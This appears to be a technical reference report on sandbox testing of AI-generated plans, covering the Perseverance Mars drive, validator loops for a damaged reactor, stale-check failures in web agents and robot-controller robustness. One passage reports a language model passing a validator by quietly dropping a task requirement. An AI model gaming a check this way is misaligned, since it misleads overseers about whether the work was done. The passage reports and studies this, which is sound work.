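# Sandbox testing of AI-generated plans under unfamiliar and adversarial conditions

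## Plans, controllers and sandboxes

Sandbox testing of AI-generated plans means trying out an AI system's proposed course of action in a bounded, monitored environment before anyone carries it out for real. The plan might be a sequence of robot motions, new settings for a chemical plant or a series of commands on a computer network. Engineers have tried out designs in simulators and on test rigs for decades, but an AI system can produce a new proposal for every situation, including ones the test writers never considered. Most of the difficulty lies in the unusual cases: broken equipment, conditions unlike anything in the training data, and opponents who want the plan to fail.

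NASA used a plan, a controller and a sandbox together in a drive on Mars. On 8 and 10 December 2025, its Perseverance rover followed routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned from orbital images and terrain-slope data. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so operators on Earth can't steer it live. They send a list of waypoints and find out later how the drive went. Before sending Claude's waypoints, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They also looked at ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen and adjusted the route at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover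 Drive*. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

### Plan, controller, generator

The list of waypoints is a *plan*, a sequence of actions meant for one situation and not yet carried out. Claude is the *generator*, the AI system that produces plans. Perseverance's own navigation software, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints. AutoNav is a *controller* (or *policy*), a rule that picks the next action based on what the machine observes. In the textbook chapter *Agents and Environments*, the controller receives readings from a body's sensors and sends commands to its actuators, the motors or valves that turn those commands into movement. Engineers wrote the rules for older controllers, but a *learned controller* gets its rule from training.

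A fixed plan runs as written, even if a boulder turns out to sit on its third waypoint. A controller responds to each new reading instead of following a list of steps. Many real systems, such as the Perseverance rover, use both, with a plan that sets targets and a controller that works out how to reach them.

### States, rollouts and specifications

A little notation makes the difference exact. The *state* is everything about the machine and its surroundings that bears on what happens next: for the rover, its position, tilt and wheel speeds, and the soil underneath. A *disturbance* is anything that changes the course of events without the plan or controller having chosen it. Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as examples. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*,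 write the next state as a function of the present state and the disturbance, with the behaviour of the machine folded into the function. Pulling the action out as a separate term gives

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

where s is the state, a the action, x the disturbance and t the time step. Under a fixed plan, someone has written down a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on before the start. Under a controller, aₜ = π(oₜ), where oₜ is what the sensors report at that moment and π is the rule. A generator sits outside the loop. It takes a description of the situation and returns the whole list of actions, and a generator based on a language model may return a different list the next time.

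Running the equation forward from a starting state produces a *rollout*, which is one run of a plan or controller and its record. To judge a rollout, the tester needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what must or must never happen during execution. Corso and colleagues give an example for aircraft, in which two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, this rule is written □¬(dₕ < 500 ∧ dᵥ < 100), where dₕ and dᵥ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet, □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and a mile apart vertically satisfy the rule, because breaking it requires both distances to be too small. Since the formal version is unambiguous, a computer can check thousands of rollouts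 against it.

A single rollout that breaks a "never" rule shows that the rule doesn't always hold. The starting state and the events that led to the violation are called a *counterexample*. "The vehicle eventually reaches its goal" is harder to refute, because a vehicle that hasn't arrived yet might still do so. The corresponding example in Corso and colleagues therefore sets a deadline, requiring the distance to the goal to fall below 10 feet within 100 seconds.

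### Why a test of one is not a test of the others

A rollout of a plan yields evidence about that list of actions, from that starting state, under those disturbances. It says little about the controller underneath, which may never have met an obstacle during the run. Nor can a good controller always rescue a bad plan. AutoNav has only the rover's own view and cannot plan far ahead, so it may be no help if the next waypoint lies across deep sand. (An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.)

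Self-driving research has measured how much the results of open-loop and closed-loop tests can differ. In an open-loop test, the driving system receives a recorded moment of traffic and proposes a path, which the tester scores, traditionally by its distance from the path a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system drives through a simulated town, and each action changes its next input. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven systems. UniAD had the smallest path error (0.73) but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger path error (0.92) and the best driving score, 65.89. Across the seven systems, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group.

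The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces part of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests to the states from which each test starts. In an open-loop test, the system plans a path from places the human driver reached. In a closed-loop test, it acts from wherever its own earlier actions have put it, and small errors can lead it to places no good driver would be. Scoring a system by its distance from the human's path also penalizes it for choosing a different but good path.

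Better scoring removes much of the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results. Newer open-loop scores check the planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress along the route. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between such a score and closed-loop driving for the eight systems with complete data. That is a small sample, and some systems still ranked differently on the two tests. SafeDrive, a cautious system, came third on its planned paths and fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the closed-loop test's penalties for going too slowly. Tests of planned paths can therefore be decent evidence of how a system drives if they measure the right things, but they remain a proxy for closed-loop tests.

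The problem with the generator is that its results vary from one attempt to the next. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of several language models twenty times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts, but it succeeded all twenty times on only 47.53% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.37% of single attempts and all twenty times on 17.60% of the tasks, so about seven in ten of its successful runs came on tasks that it also failed at least once. Someone who watched one of those runs and correctly approved it would have had little reason to trust the next.

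These agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so they are controllers as well as generators. A system that writes its whole plan in advance has the same problem if its output varies. The steps can vary even when the outcome does not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcome and consistency of path as separate properties, and warns that changing the sequence of actions changes how an agent can fail. Different plans generated from the same request may therefore need separate tests.

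### What makes a sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox is a place where an untrusted program runs with restricted permissions. A sandbox for testing plans must also let the tester learn from the run. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means to isolate, monitor and stop the run and to keep the evidence. It divides the sandbox into eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), and illustrates them with a warehouse robot that moves around and handles goods.

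| Part | Meaning | Warehouse robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U, system under test | whatever the sandbox is judging | the robot's controller |
| E, environment | the stand-in for the real surroundings | a modelled warehouse, plus a real gripper acting on a contained load |
| B, boundary | what keeps effects inside | a separated network and a guarded work cell |
| C, controllable inputs | what the experimenter can vary | where objects lie, how long signals take |
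| M, monitors | what the apparatus measures | contact force, times of commands |
| I, interventions | means of stopping or altering a run | a safety relay that trips if contact exceeds the permitted range |
| A, saved evidence | the record for later review | traces, controller version, gripper calibration |
| R, residual risk | what the test leaves open | contact with people, untried combinations of delays |

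The security engineer's sandbox is roughly B on its own. The other parts determine what a result means. U may be a single plan, a controller or a generator, and leaving this vague in a report can lead to the same mix-ups as in the driving tests. Disturbances enter through C, so the test cannot cover a disturbance that the experimenter cannot produce. A also matters, because a missing calibration file can stop an otherwise complete record of forces from supporting a claim about safe contact. Singh and colleagues hold that a claim about real use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs.

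A sandbox can contain real hardware, such as the gripper in the warehouse example, or be a supervised trial in the real world, as long as the actions have no intended effect outside the boundary.

A sandbox is easy to confuse with a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing systems. Li and colleagues give the two separate names. Thinkingbox is their sandbox, which gives each attempt a fresh, isolated copy of the business records and logs what happens. Thinkingbox-Bench is the set of 507 tasks that runs inside it. A high score on those tasks does not show whether a plan for some other situation would work, though the same sandbox could host a test of that plan.

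A *simulator* is a program that computes what would happen. It can supply the environment, E, but someone still has to decide what to vary, measure and save. Some sandboxes have no simulator. One example is a spare network of real computers with no connection to the one in use.

A *digital twin* is a simulation that its operators keep matched to one real installation, usually by feeding it live measurements. JPL uses the term for its virtual Perseverance. When a plan is tested on a digital twin, the rollout can begin from the real machine's current state instead of a typical one. However, the data link gives an attacker another way in, and if it can carry commands back to the real equipment, the sandbox is not fully isolated.

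### Ordinary and unusual conditions

Most of what follows is about the conditions under which the tester runs the rollout, and five terms recur. Here is what each might mean for the warehouse robot.

- *Nominal* conditions are the ordinary circumstances for which engineers designed or trained the system, such as boxes of the usual sizes on a dry floor.
- *Out-of-distribution* conditions are unlike what some stated reference distribution, usually the training data, would produce, such as a half-full barrel whose contents slosh when the training loads were all rigid.
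- A *boundary state* lies close to the line between success and failure or to the edge of the permitted operating range, such as a load of 24.9 kg on an arm with a limit of 25.
- A *novel state* is unlike any that the testers have already tried, such as an ordinary box with one camera failing halfway through the lift.
- Under *adversarial* conditions, a person or a search program picks the circumstances in order to make the system fail, for example by hunting for the one box position that makes the gripper slip.

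The categories overlap. The 24.9 kg box could be perfectly familiar from training and still be new to the test record.

### A reactor that loses half its cooling

A small recurring example in this report is modelled on a situation in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), which comes with a simulated stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which a continuous flow of chemicals reacts and gives off heat. As deposits foul the cooling surfaces, the cooling valve opens further until it is fully open. After that, cooling alone cannot hold the temperature, and the reactor has to be fed more slowly. A language model may propose new targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow, but it is not authorised to carry them out. A separate check accepts or rejects each proposal, and conventional control loops run the valves. The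 language model is the generator, its proposed targets are the plan, and the control loops are the controllers.

The version here is a simplified linear model in which heat output is proportional to throughput, the rate at which material passes through the reactor, whatever the temperature. In real chemistry, temperature affects the reaction rate. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant in which the rate contains the factor exp[−(Eₐ/R)(1/T − 1/T₀)], where T is the temperature, T₀ a reference temperature, Eₐ the energy barrier to the reaction and R the gas constant, so a hotter mixture reacts faster. The reactor in that plant absorbs heat, which damps the effect. In a reactor that gives off heat, warming speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. The linear model leaves out these temperature effects to keep the arithmetic simple.

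At full throughput, the reactor produces 100 kW of heat and has 120 kW of cooling. Then a fault halves the cooling to 60 kW. The reactor now produces 40 kW more heat than the cooling can remove, so the temperature starts to climb. An AI system receives a description of the fault and proposes a plan with a single action, cutting throughput to 55% of normal, which would reduce the heat to 55 kW.

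## The test between proposing a plan and carrying it out

Before the reactor plan is used to operate the valves, a *validator*, the component that accepts or rejects a plan, can check it and test it on a copy of the plant. If the plan fails, the language model receives the reason and proposes another. Engineers have built versions of this loop for chemical plants, computer networks and household robots.

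### One pass through the loop

Vyas and colleagues, whose tutorial supplied the reactor, write the loop as three equations. With s for the state, as before, the first one assembles the prompt p:

pₜ = Φ(sₜ, fₜ, R(K, sₜ, fₜ), hₜ)

The fault f comes from monitoring software. K is a store of facts about the plant, such as which valve feeds which vessel and what the limits are, and R retrieves the facts that matter for this fault. The history h holds the reasons for earlier rejections, so it starts out empty. The language model π then makes a proposal:

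âₜ ~ π(· | pₜ), with âₜ in A

The sign ~ means that the proposal is a random draw. A is the set of actions that the model may propose, which for the reactor means only new targets for the control loops. Last comes the verdict:

zₜ = V(sₜ, âₜ, K, M)

V is the validator and M is its model of the plant, which can be as simple as a table of permitted transitions or as detailed as a digital twin. The plan goes ahead only if z is "accept". Otherwise the reason for the rejection is added to h, and the loop starts again with a new prompt. After a fixed budget of attempts, control passes to a fallback that engineers prepared in advance. For the reactor, that might mean shutting off the feed.

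The equations take the current state as given, but someone has to copy it into the sandbox first. For a software agent, the copy may need to include more than one machine. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's environment, covers local files and remote services and keeps both consistent with the agent's memory. After a cyberattack, the defenders don't know the state they need to copy. Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, use a language model to guess the attacker's steps from security alerts. They replay the guess in a digital twin of the network and give the model any mismatches with the real alerts so it can revise its guess once. In the simplest of their three attacks, the guesses included an average of 50% of the five steps before the replay and 60% after the revision. A recovery plan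 can therefore pass its test in a sandbox that doesn't match the real network.

A rejection has to include enough information for the planner to improve its next attempt. Vyas and colleagues recommend stating which limit the plan broke, by how much, and on which actuator. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online artificial society of language-model agents, in which a simulator finds the first step in a plan that breaks the society's rules. The system first tries simple repairs, such as adding a meal before a work shift or buying a smaller quantity, and replans from scratch only if those fail.

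A language model can also satisfy the validator by dropping part of the task. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a request for two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. After the validator reported a collision, the model sometimes sent the trucks one after the other. The validator accepted the new plan because it was safe and the validator could not detect that the "in parallel" requirement had been dropped. The researchers counted these cases as failures.

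Retries take time, and each one increases the chance that the generator will produce a plan that passes only because of a flaw in the simulator. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting how often the same category of failure may recur, instead of just counting attempts. A model that has proposed an unreachable temperature three times probably won't do better on the fourth attempt.

### Checking the parts and checking the physics

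A *symbolic validator* checks a plan against explicit rules about what exists and what each action requires. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, wrote one for household robots in about 250 lines of Python. It tracks five facts: where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. "Pick" requires that the robot has found something and has an empty hand. "Place" requires that it is holding an object and has arrived at the right spot. The program updates the five facts after each action, stops at the first action whose requirements aren't met and returns a specific reason, such as that the plan picks up a potato before finding it. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, so a planner can make many attempts.

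Because these rules contain no physics, a symbolic validator can confirm that a temperature target is within the permitted range, but not that the cooling is strong enough to reach it. A *simulation-based validator* copies the plant's state into a digital twin, applies the plan and computes what happens next. Vyas and colleagues would accept the plan only if the plant reaches a safe state soon enough, stays there, spends limited time in unsafe conditions and pushes no actuator past its limits. Even a short simulation takes up most of the time spent on an attempt, so the budget has to be small.

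The damaged reactor makes 100 kW of heat at full throughput and has 60 kW of cooling left. Here is how three proposals for it would fare.

| Proposal | Symbolic check | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the standby cooler (the plant has none) | Fails: no such part | Not needed |
| Cut throughput to 65% | Passes: the setting exists and 65% is allowed | Fails: 65 kW of heat against 60 kW of cooling |
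| Cut throughput to 55% | Passes | Passes: 55 kW of heat against 60 kW of cooling |

Under the 55% plan, full cooling removes 5 kW more heat than the reactor produces, so the temperature stops rising and then falls. Once it reaches the target, the control loop reduces cooling to 55 kW, about 92% of the remaining capacity. The failed 65% plan is also useful if the rejection message includes the 5 kW shortfall at full cooling, because the model can then calculate that throughput must be below 60%.

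Many faults require both a new operating mode and new settings within it. For these, Vyas and colleagues recommend checking the mode symbolically, then testing the settings in a simulation. The loop must record which check failed, because otherwise the model may abandon a good operating mode over one bad temperature target.

Simulation can also miss faults, because it reproduces only those that someone has put into the model, and its results depend on the model being right about the rest of the plant. Neither type of validator can check whether a plan does what the user wanted unless someone has written that into the specification.

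### Results from plants, networks and kitchens

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built the full loop and tested it on two simulated plants. Software detects the fault, one language-model agent chooses a recovery path, and another turns it into commands or settings. Ordinary code then runs the simulation and applies the acceptance rules. The researchers allowed up to five reprompts and counted a run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even if the plant stayed safe. They tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, ten times on each fault.

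The first plant mixes liquids in four tanks and has a main pump and a bypass pump. In 50 runs per model covering the plant's five faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time and GPT-4o-mini succeeded 41 times. (The published totals, 60 and 51 out of 60, appear to include ten runs without a fault.) GPT-4o-mini never left out a needed valve or pump. However, when the main pump was degraded, it often switched that pump on as well as the correct equipment, and when only a sensor had failed, it sometimes used the bypass route unnecessarily.

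On the second plant, the stirred-tank reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. They differed most when the cooling valve was stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini solved all ten of those runs, usually after about two rejections. GPT-4o-mini solved four, all on its first proposal. In the other six, the simulator correctly blocked its bad plans, but the rejections didn't help the model find a good one before its budget ran out.

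Gao and colleagues used a twin of a company network with about 33 components to test recovery from cyberattacks. At each decision, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model proposes two recovery actions and generates two possible continuations of the recovery after each. Another model turns the actions into commands. The validator first checks that the files, services and network paths in the commands exist, then runs the commands in the twin and checks that they had the intended effect. If any command fails, the system rejects the whole proposal. If it rejects both proposals, it takes no action.

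Every trial starts from the same saved copy of the twin's state, so a proposal can't benefit from repairs that an earlier trial left behind. The system recovered the network in 90%, 88% and 86% of runs on the three attacks, compared with 72%, 67% and 60% for the best of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on each attack. These results don't show how much of the difference came from testing in the twin, because the system also had its own fine-tuned model and planning method.

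Bui and colleagues compared their household-robot planner, SAGE, with one that writes its whole plan in a single attempt. Failures caused by unmet requirements, such as reaching into a closed fridge, fell from 4.5% to 0.27% with SAGE. But the 38 test tasks overlap with the example plans in SAGE's memory, which may account for some of the improvement. A better test is to add only the symbolic check to the single-attempt planner, which has no such memory. This raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. The simulator doesn't use the check's rules to accept or reject steps, so it provides an independent measure of the check. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already worked in stages.

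On a separate household benchmark, VirtualHome, the check removed redundant steps from every model's plans but did not make the plans achieve their goals more often. A robot can carry out every step of a plan and still fail to achieve the goal, for example by putting the wrong mug in the dishwasher.

The plant, network and household experiments all ran in simulation, including the "real" runs after a plan had passed. They therefore show how well a generator can find plans that its validator accepts, but little about how often an accepted plan would fail outside simulation. The Perseverance drives are an exception because the rover carried out the approved routes on Mars, but there were only two drives, and human engineers had reviewed both.

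### When the state changes after the test

A plan is tested on a copy of the real system, and that system may change before anyone carries out the plan. Suppose the reactor's cooling surfaces keep fouling after the copy is made, and cooling capacity drops by 6 kW a minute. The 55% plan would lose its 5 kW margin in 50 seconds. In *From Detection to Action*, the reactor runs took 52 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 43 with GPT-4o-mini, so even an accurate simulation could approve a plan that is already too weak.

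In the cyberattack experiments, planning took between 80 and 107 minutes per recovery, while the chosen commands ran in under two and a half minutes. The planning was spread over many decisions, so no single plan was that old when it was carried out. But the planning model assumes that a safe machine stays safe, and a real attacker could keep moving through the network during the planning.

Computer security researchers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. A program checks a condition and then acts as though it still holds. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 while the agent is thinking, and changes to $700 before the agent clicks. In other tasks, an advertisement slides over the intended button or a login code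 expires. All ten agents failed in at least one of these ways. Agents that identified buttons by their place in the page's code, instead of by screen coordinates, often clicked the right button when an advertisement moved, but they still bought tickets after the price had changed.

The changes can be ordinary events or deliberate attacks. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 office, banking and travel tasks for agents and judged that 56 contained a check that another party could invalidate before the agent acted on it.

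### Rechecking, planning less far ahead and undoing

The obvious remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues record changes to the web page while the agent plans, and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the period when the page can change unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't eliminate that period, because a browser doesn't let an outside program freeze the page.

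Lilienthal and Hong merged the check and the action into a single operation, which cut the average gap between them from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Along with two other defences, this reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. The reduction was probably modest because the system could merge only the vulnerable pairs of steps that their automatic detector found. The detector caught only 14% of these pairs in plans that the agent itself had written.

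A recheck must also test the right condition. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is about to put a validated set of data into use. The record's version number changes both when an auditor adds a harmless note and when the data fail a later validation, but only the failure makes the action unsafe. Comparing version numbers would stop the agent in both cases, while checking whether the data are still valid would stop it only in the unsafe one. The validity check, however, protects only against problems that its author thought to include. For the reactor, the useful condition is that cooling still exceeds 55 kW, and an operator who rechecked only the temperature could miss that cooling had fallen too low.

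*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) shows that when agents share a memory over a network, an agent can still follow a plan that another agent derived from old information, even with fully up-to-date information of its own. The proposed system records the inputs used to make each plan and requests a new plan if those inputs have changed. Each check delays the agent when it is ready to act.

Planning only a few steps ahead leaves less time for things to change, but it requires more frequent planning. For the reactor, it could mean cutting throughput slightly, taking a new measurement and then cutting again. *SyncPlan* (2026), which coordinates teams in a game, describes replanning at every step as prohibitively demanding and uses a small detector to detect when the current plan is out of date. Fan and colleagues also point out that an agent that only reacts can't protect long-term investments.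 It might never spend a day studying for a better job, because no single hour of study looks worthwhile. Sometimes short plans aren't possible. With a signal delay of twenty minutes, JPL can't send Perseverance a new plan after each waypoint.

When nobody can be sure that a plan is still good, it helps to be able to undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse and actions that are impossible or impractical to undo. Reducing the reactor's feed is easy to reverse, but venting its contents is not. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare in advance to undo their actions. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS groups steps into small transactions and keeps a list of what to undo.

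Restoring an agent to a saved state does not undo what it has already done in outside systems. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a bank transfer and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the transfer again but makes up a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and pays twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the remedy is to keep a record of every effect that has already left the system, though this still depends on how the bank or other service handles repeated requests. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

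When a plan takes a while to carry out, monitoring during execution can catch some changes that an earlier check could not. Monitoring still requires a safe action to switch to when something goes wrong.

### One starting state, expected conditions

Most of these systems test a plan under very few conditions, which is a limitation even if nothing changes between the test and the action. *From Detection to Action* runs each proposal from the current state with the fault the monitoring software reported, and assumes that the digital twin represents the plant well. Gao and colleagues run several trials per decision, but all of them start from one checkpoint. The trials differ in which recovery steps the model generates next, not in what the attacker does or how the network responds. SAGE's symbolic check follows a single sequence of expected effects, in which every "pick" that meets its requirements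 succeeds. The simulator in *AIvilization v0* updates the agent's own energy, money and supplies as the plan unfolds, but holds market prices at their values at the time of planning.

The reactor plan has had one simulation, which assumed exactly 60 kW of cooling, accurate sensors and a throughput that drops to 55% the moment the command arrives. Testing more starting states and disturbances would take more simulation time, and someone would have to choose which to include.

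## Why success in ordinary conditions does not carry over

If the damaged reactor has only 54 kW of cooling instead of the simulated 60, the 55% plan lets the temperature climb. Anyone can foresee that failure by using the model to calculate where the plan stops working. Nobody has such a simple model of a learned controller. Robot arms that succeed in about 95% of ordinary trials have fallen below 30% after testers moved a camera or changed the arm's starting pose, and the drop was hard to predict from their ordinary scores.

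### What out-of-distribution means

A probability distribution describes which situations arise and how often. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for what a robot encounters when test conditions differ from those in its training data. Under a more exact definition, a situation is OOD relative to a reference distribution P if it falls outside a chosen region that contains nearly all of P's probability, say 99.9%.

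Whether a situation is OOD depends on the choice of P, which may be the training data, the test suite or the range of conditions in which the owner intends to use the system. If a warehouse manager moves the robot's camera to the opposite wall, the new view is OOD relative to the training images, but it is still within the intended range if the manual allows any camera position. Whether a situation is OOD also depends on which features are compared. For example, a new lamp changes almost every pixel of the image but not the positions of the objects.

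*Distribution shift* is a difference between the reference distribution and the one the system meets in use. It can occur without any new situations. If half-full barrels made up 1% of the training loads but make up 40% of the loads at a new site, the robot's success rate can fall even though it has handled many of them.

A condition can be rare, difficult or adversarial without being out-of-distribution (OOD). A cooling valve that jams once in twenty years is rare at the plant, but jams are well within the training distribution of a controller that practised on thousands of simulated ones. Wet glass bottles may be difficult for a robot that still drops every third one after a year of training on them. An opponent or a search program could find a box position that makes the gripper slip without leaving the training distribution, since that position may be just three centimetres from the usual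 one.

An OOD situation can also be harmless. New wallpaper behind the shelves may be unlike anything in the training images yet not affect how well the robot picks up boxes. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue for judging the competence of the whole robot under OOD conditions, rather than only the learned component that receives the strange input.

### Moving the camera, the objects and the arm

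Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does 40 household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The controllers are mostly *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Most of the controllers learned from demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice by eye. A high score therefore shows only how well a controller performs in situations very close to its training data.

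Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one thing at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the image quality. The success rate of the model π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT fell less, from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% on the same two changes, and still reached 92.4% with new backgrounds. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some swing the camera by up to 75 degrees or double its distance.

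The published benchmark of 10,030 task variants excludes those that all or most models solved, which lowers scores. The effect on OpenVLA-OFT was small, as its score with a moved camera fell from 59.7% to 56.4%. The same model was also tested with pairs of disturbances. If two disturbances each halve the success rate, multiplying their effects predicts that together they will cut it to a quarter. The pairs consistently did more damage than multiplication predicts, so testing disturbances one at a time can make a controller look safer than it is.

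OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored above 90% on the standard test, but their scores nearly collapsed when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects farther from their usual places or asked for a different task in a familiar scene. The best score with moved objects was 38%, by π0.5 on one group of ten tasks where the other two models scored zero.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept the tasks fixed and changed the robot's hardware and setup in eleven ways, such as twisting a camera mount, miscalibrating the arm or wearing down the gripper pads. Each change had five levels of severity, and nine models ran 881,500 trials in all. For the eight models tested on every group of tasks, the pooled success rate was 0.932 with unchanged hardware, 0.914 at the mildest level, 0.767 at the third and 0.509 at the fifth. The tasks were still possible under nearly every condition, since either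 a controller that knew about the fault or at least one of the models could do them. The pooled figures depend on how severe the researchers made each level, and the researchers don't claim that even the mild levels match the wear and drift of real robots.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances to the images, the instruction, the robot arm's position readings, the commands sent to the arm and the scene. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs and in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% undisturbed, but with disturbances GR00T-N1.7 scored 57.38% and AVA-VLA 49.67%. Each undisturbed score comes from only 200 runs, so the two models' true undisturbed rates could differ by three or four points. Even so, a buyer who saw only the two 95% scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

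### Many rules fit the same demonstrations

Training from demonstrations adjusts a controller π until its actions match the demonstrator's. It does this by reducing the average of L(π(o), a) over the training data, where o is the sensor reading, a is the demonstrator's action and L measures the mismatch between π(o) and a. Two controllers that agree on every training example get the same score, however much they differ on other inputs.

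Suppose a plan generator for the reactor has learned from fault records in which the cooling always fell to 60 kW. "Cut throughput to 55%" and "cut throughput until the heat is 5 kW below the cooling" fit those records equally well, and they give the same result in any test with 60 kW of cooling. If the cooling instead falls to 40 kW, the first rule leaves 15 kW of excess heat, while the second cuts throughput to 35%.

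Zhou and colleagues found something similar in robots that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm still reached out and closed its gripper on empty air. Reaching for the bottle and reaching for its usual place had involved the same movements throughout training, and the model had apparently learned something closer to the second.

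*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two robot controllers trained on the same tasks. π0.5 learned from demonstrations, while a language model that reasons in writing before each move learned by trial and error, with a reward for finished tasks. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, π0.5 had a success rate of 96.9%, against 74.4% for the reasoning model. When two objects swapped places, π0.5 fell to 20.8% and the reasoning model to 57.5%. When a familiar scene came with an instruction for a different task, π0.5 fell to 0.75%, mostly because it carried on with the task it had learned there, and the reasoning model scored 57.4%. The figures for π0.5 come from earlier papers, so the test conditions may not match exactly, but small differences would hardly explain a gap that large.

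An *incidental cue* is something that accompanied the right action in training but isn't what made it right, such as the usual position of an object or the overall look of a scene. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and found that its success on one group of tasks barely changed. Its good score with reworded instructions was therefore not evidence that it understood the rewording. However, Chen and colleagues found that adding irrelevant clauses to the instruction cut its success to 0.4% of the usual rate, so the instructions did still affect its behavior.

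More information can make a controller rely more on cues. In *Libra-VLA*, Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added a second image-processing network to a simple controller. Its success fell from 86.0% to 69.2% on the LIBERO tasks in which the instruction, not the scene, determines what to do. They suggest that the extra visual detail encouraged the controller to learn visual shortcuts. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a controller that receives a demonstration as part of its input. The demonstration raised success by 23.5 points over a similar model when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 point when the objects moved, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

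It can be hard to establish which cues a controller depends on. Cui and colleagues added random errors to the arm's report of its own position. Even with errors of about 5 cm and 8 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.947 and π0.5 scored 0.968, which suggests that both infer the arm's position from the images. Chen and colleagues tried errors of 1 to 5 cm and 5 to 15 degrees, and all seven of their models, including those two, kept only 29% to 51% of their ordinary success. The larger rotations may explain some of the difference, but one of the two results could also reflect how the researchers fed in the errors.

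### How small errors grow

A controller's own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar states, much as small errors take a self-driving system to places where no good driver would be. Suppose a controller makes a wrong move once in 1,000 steps and a task takes 200 steps. If it recovers immediately, it makes 0.2 wrong moves per task on average. Now suppose that the first wrong move takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every move from then on is wrong as well. The expected number of wrong moves becomes

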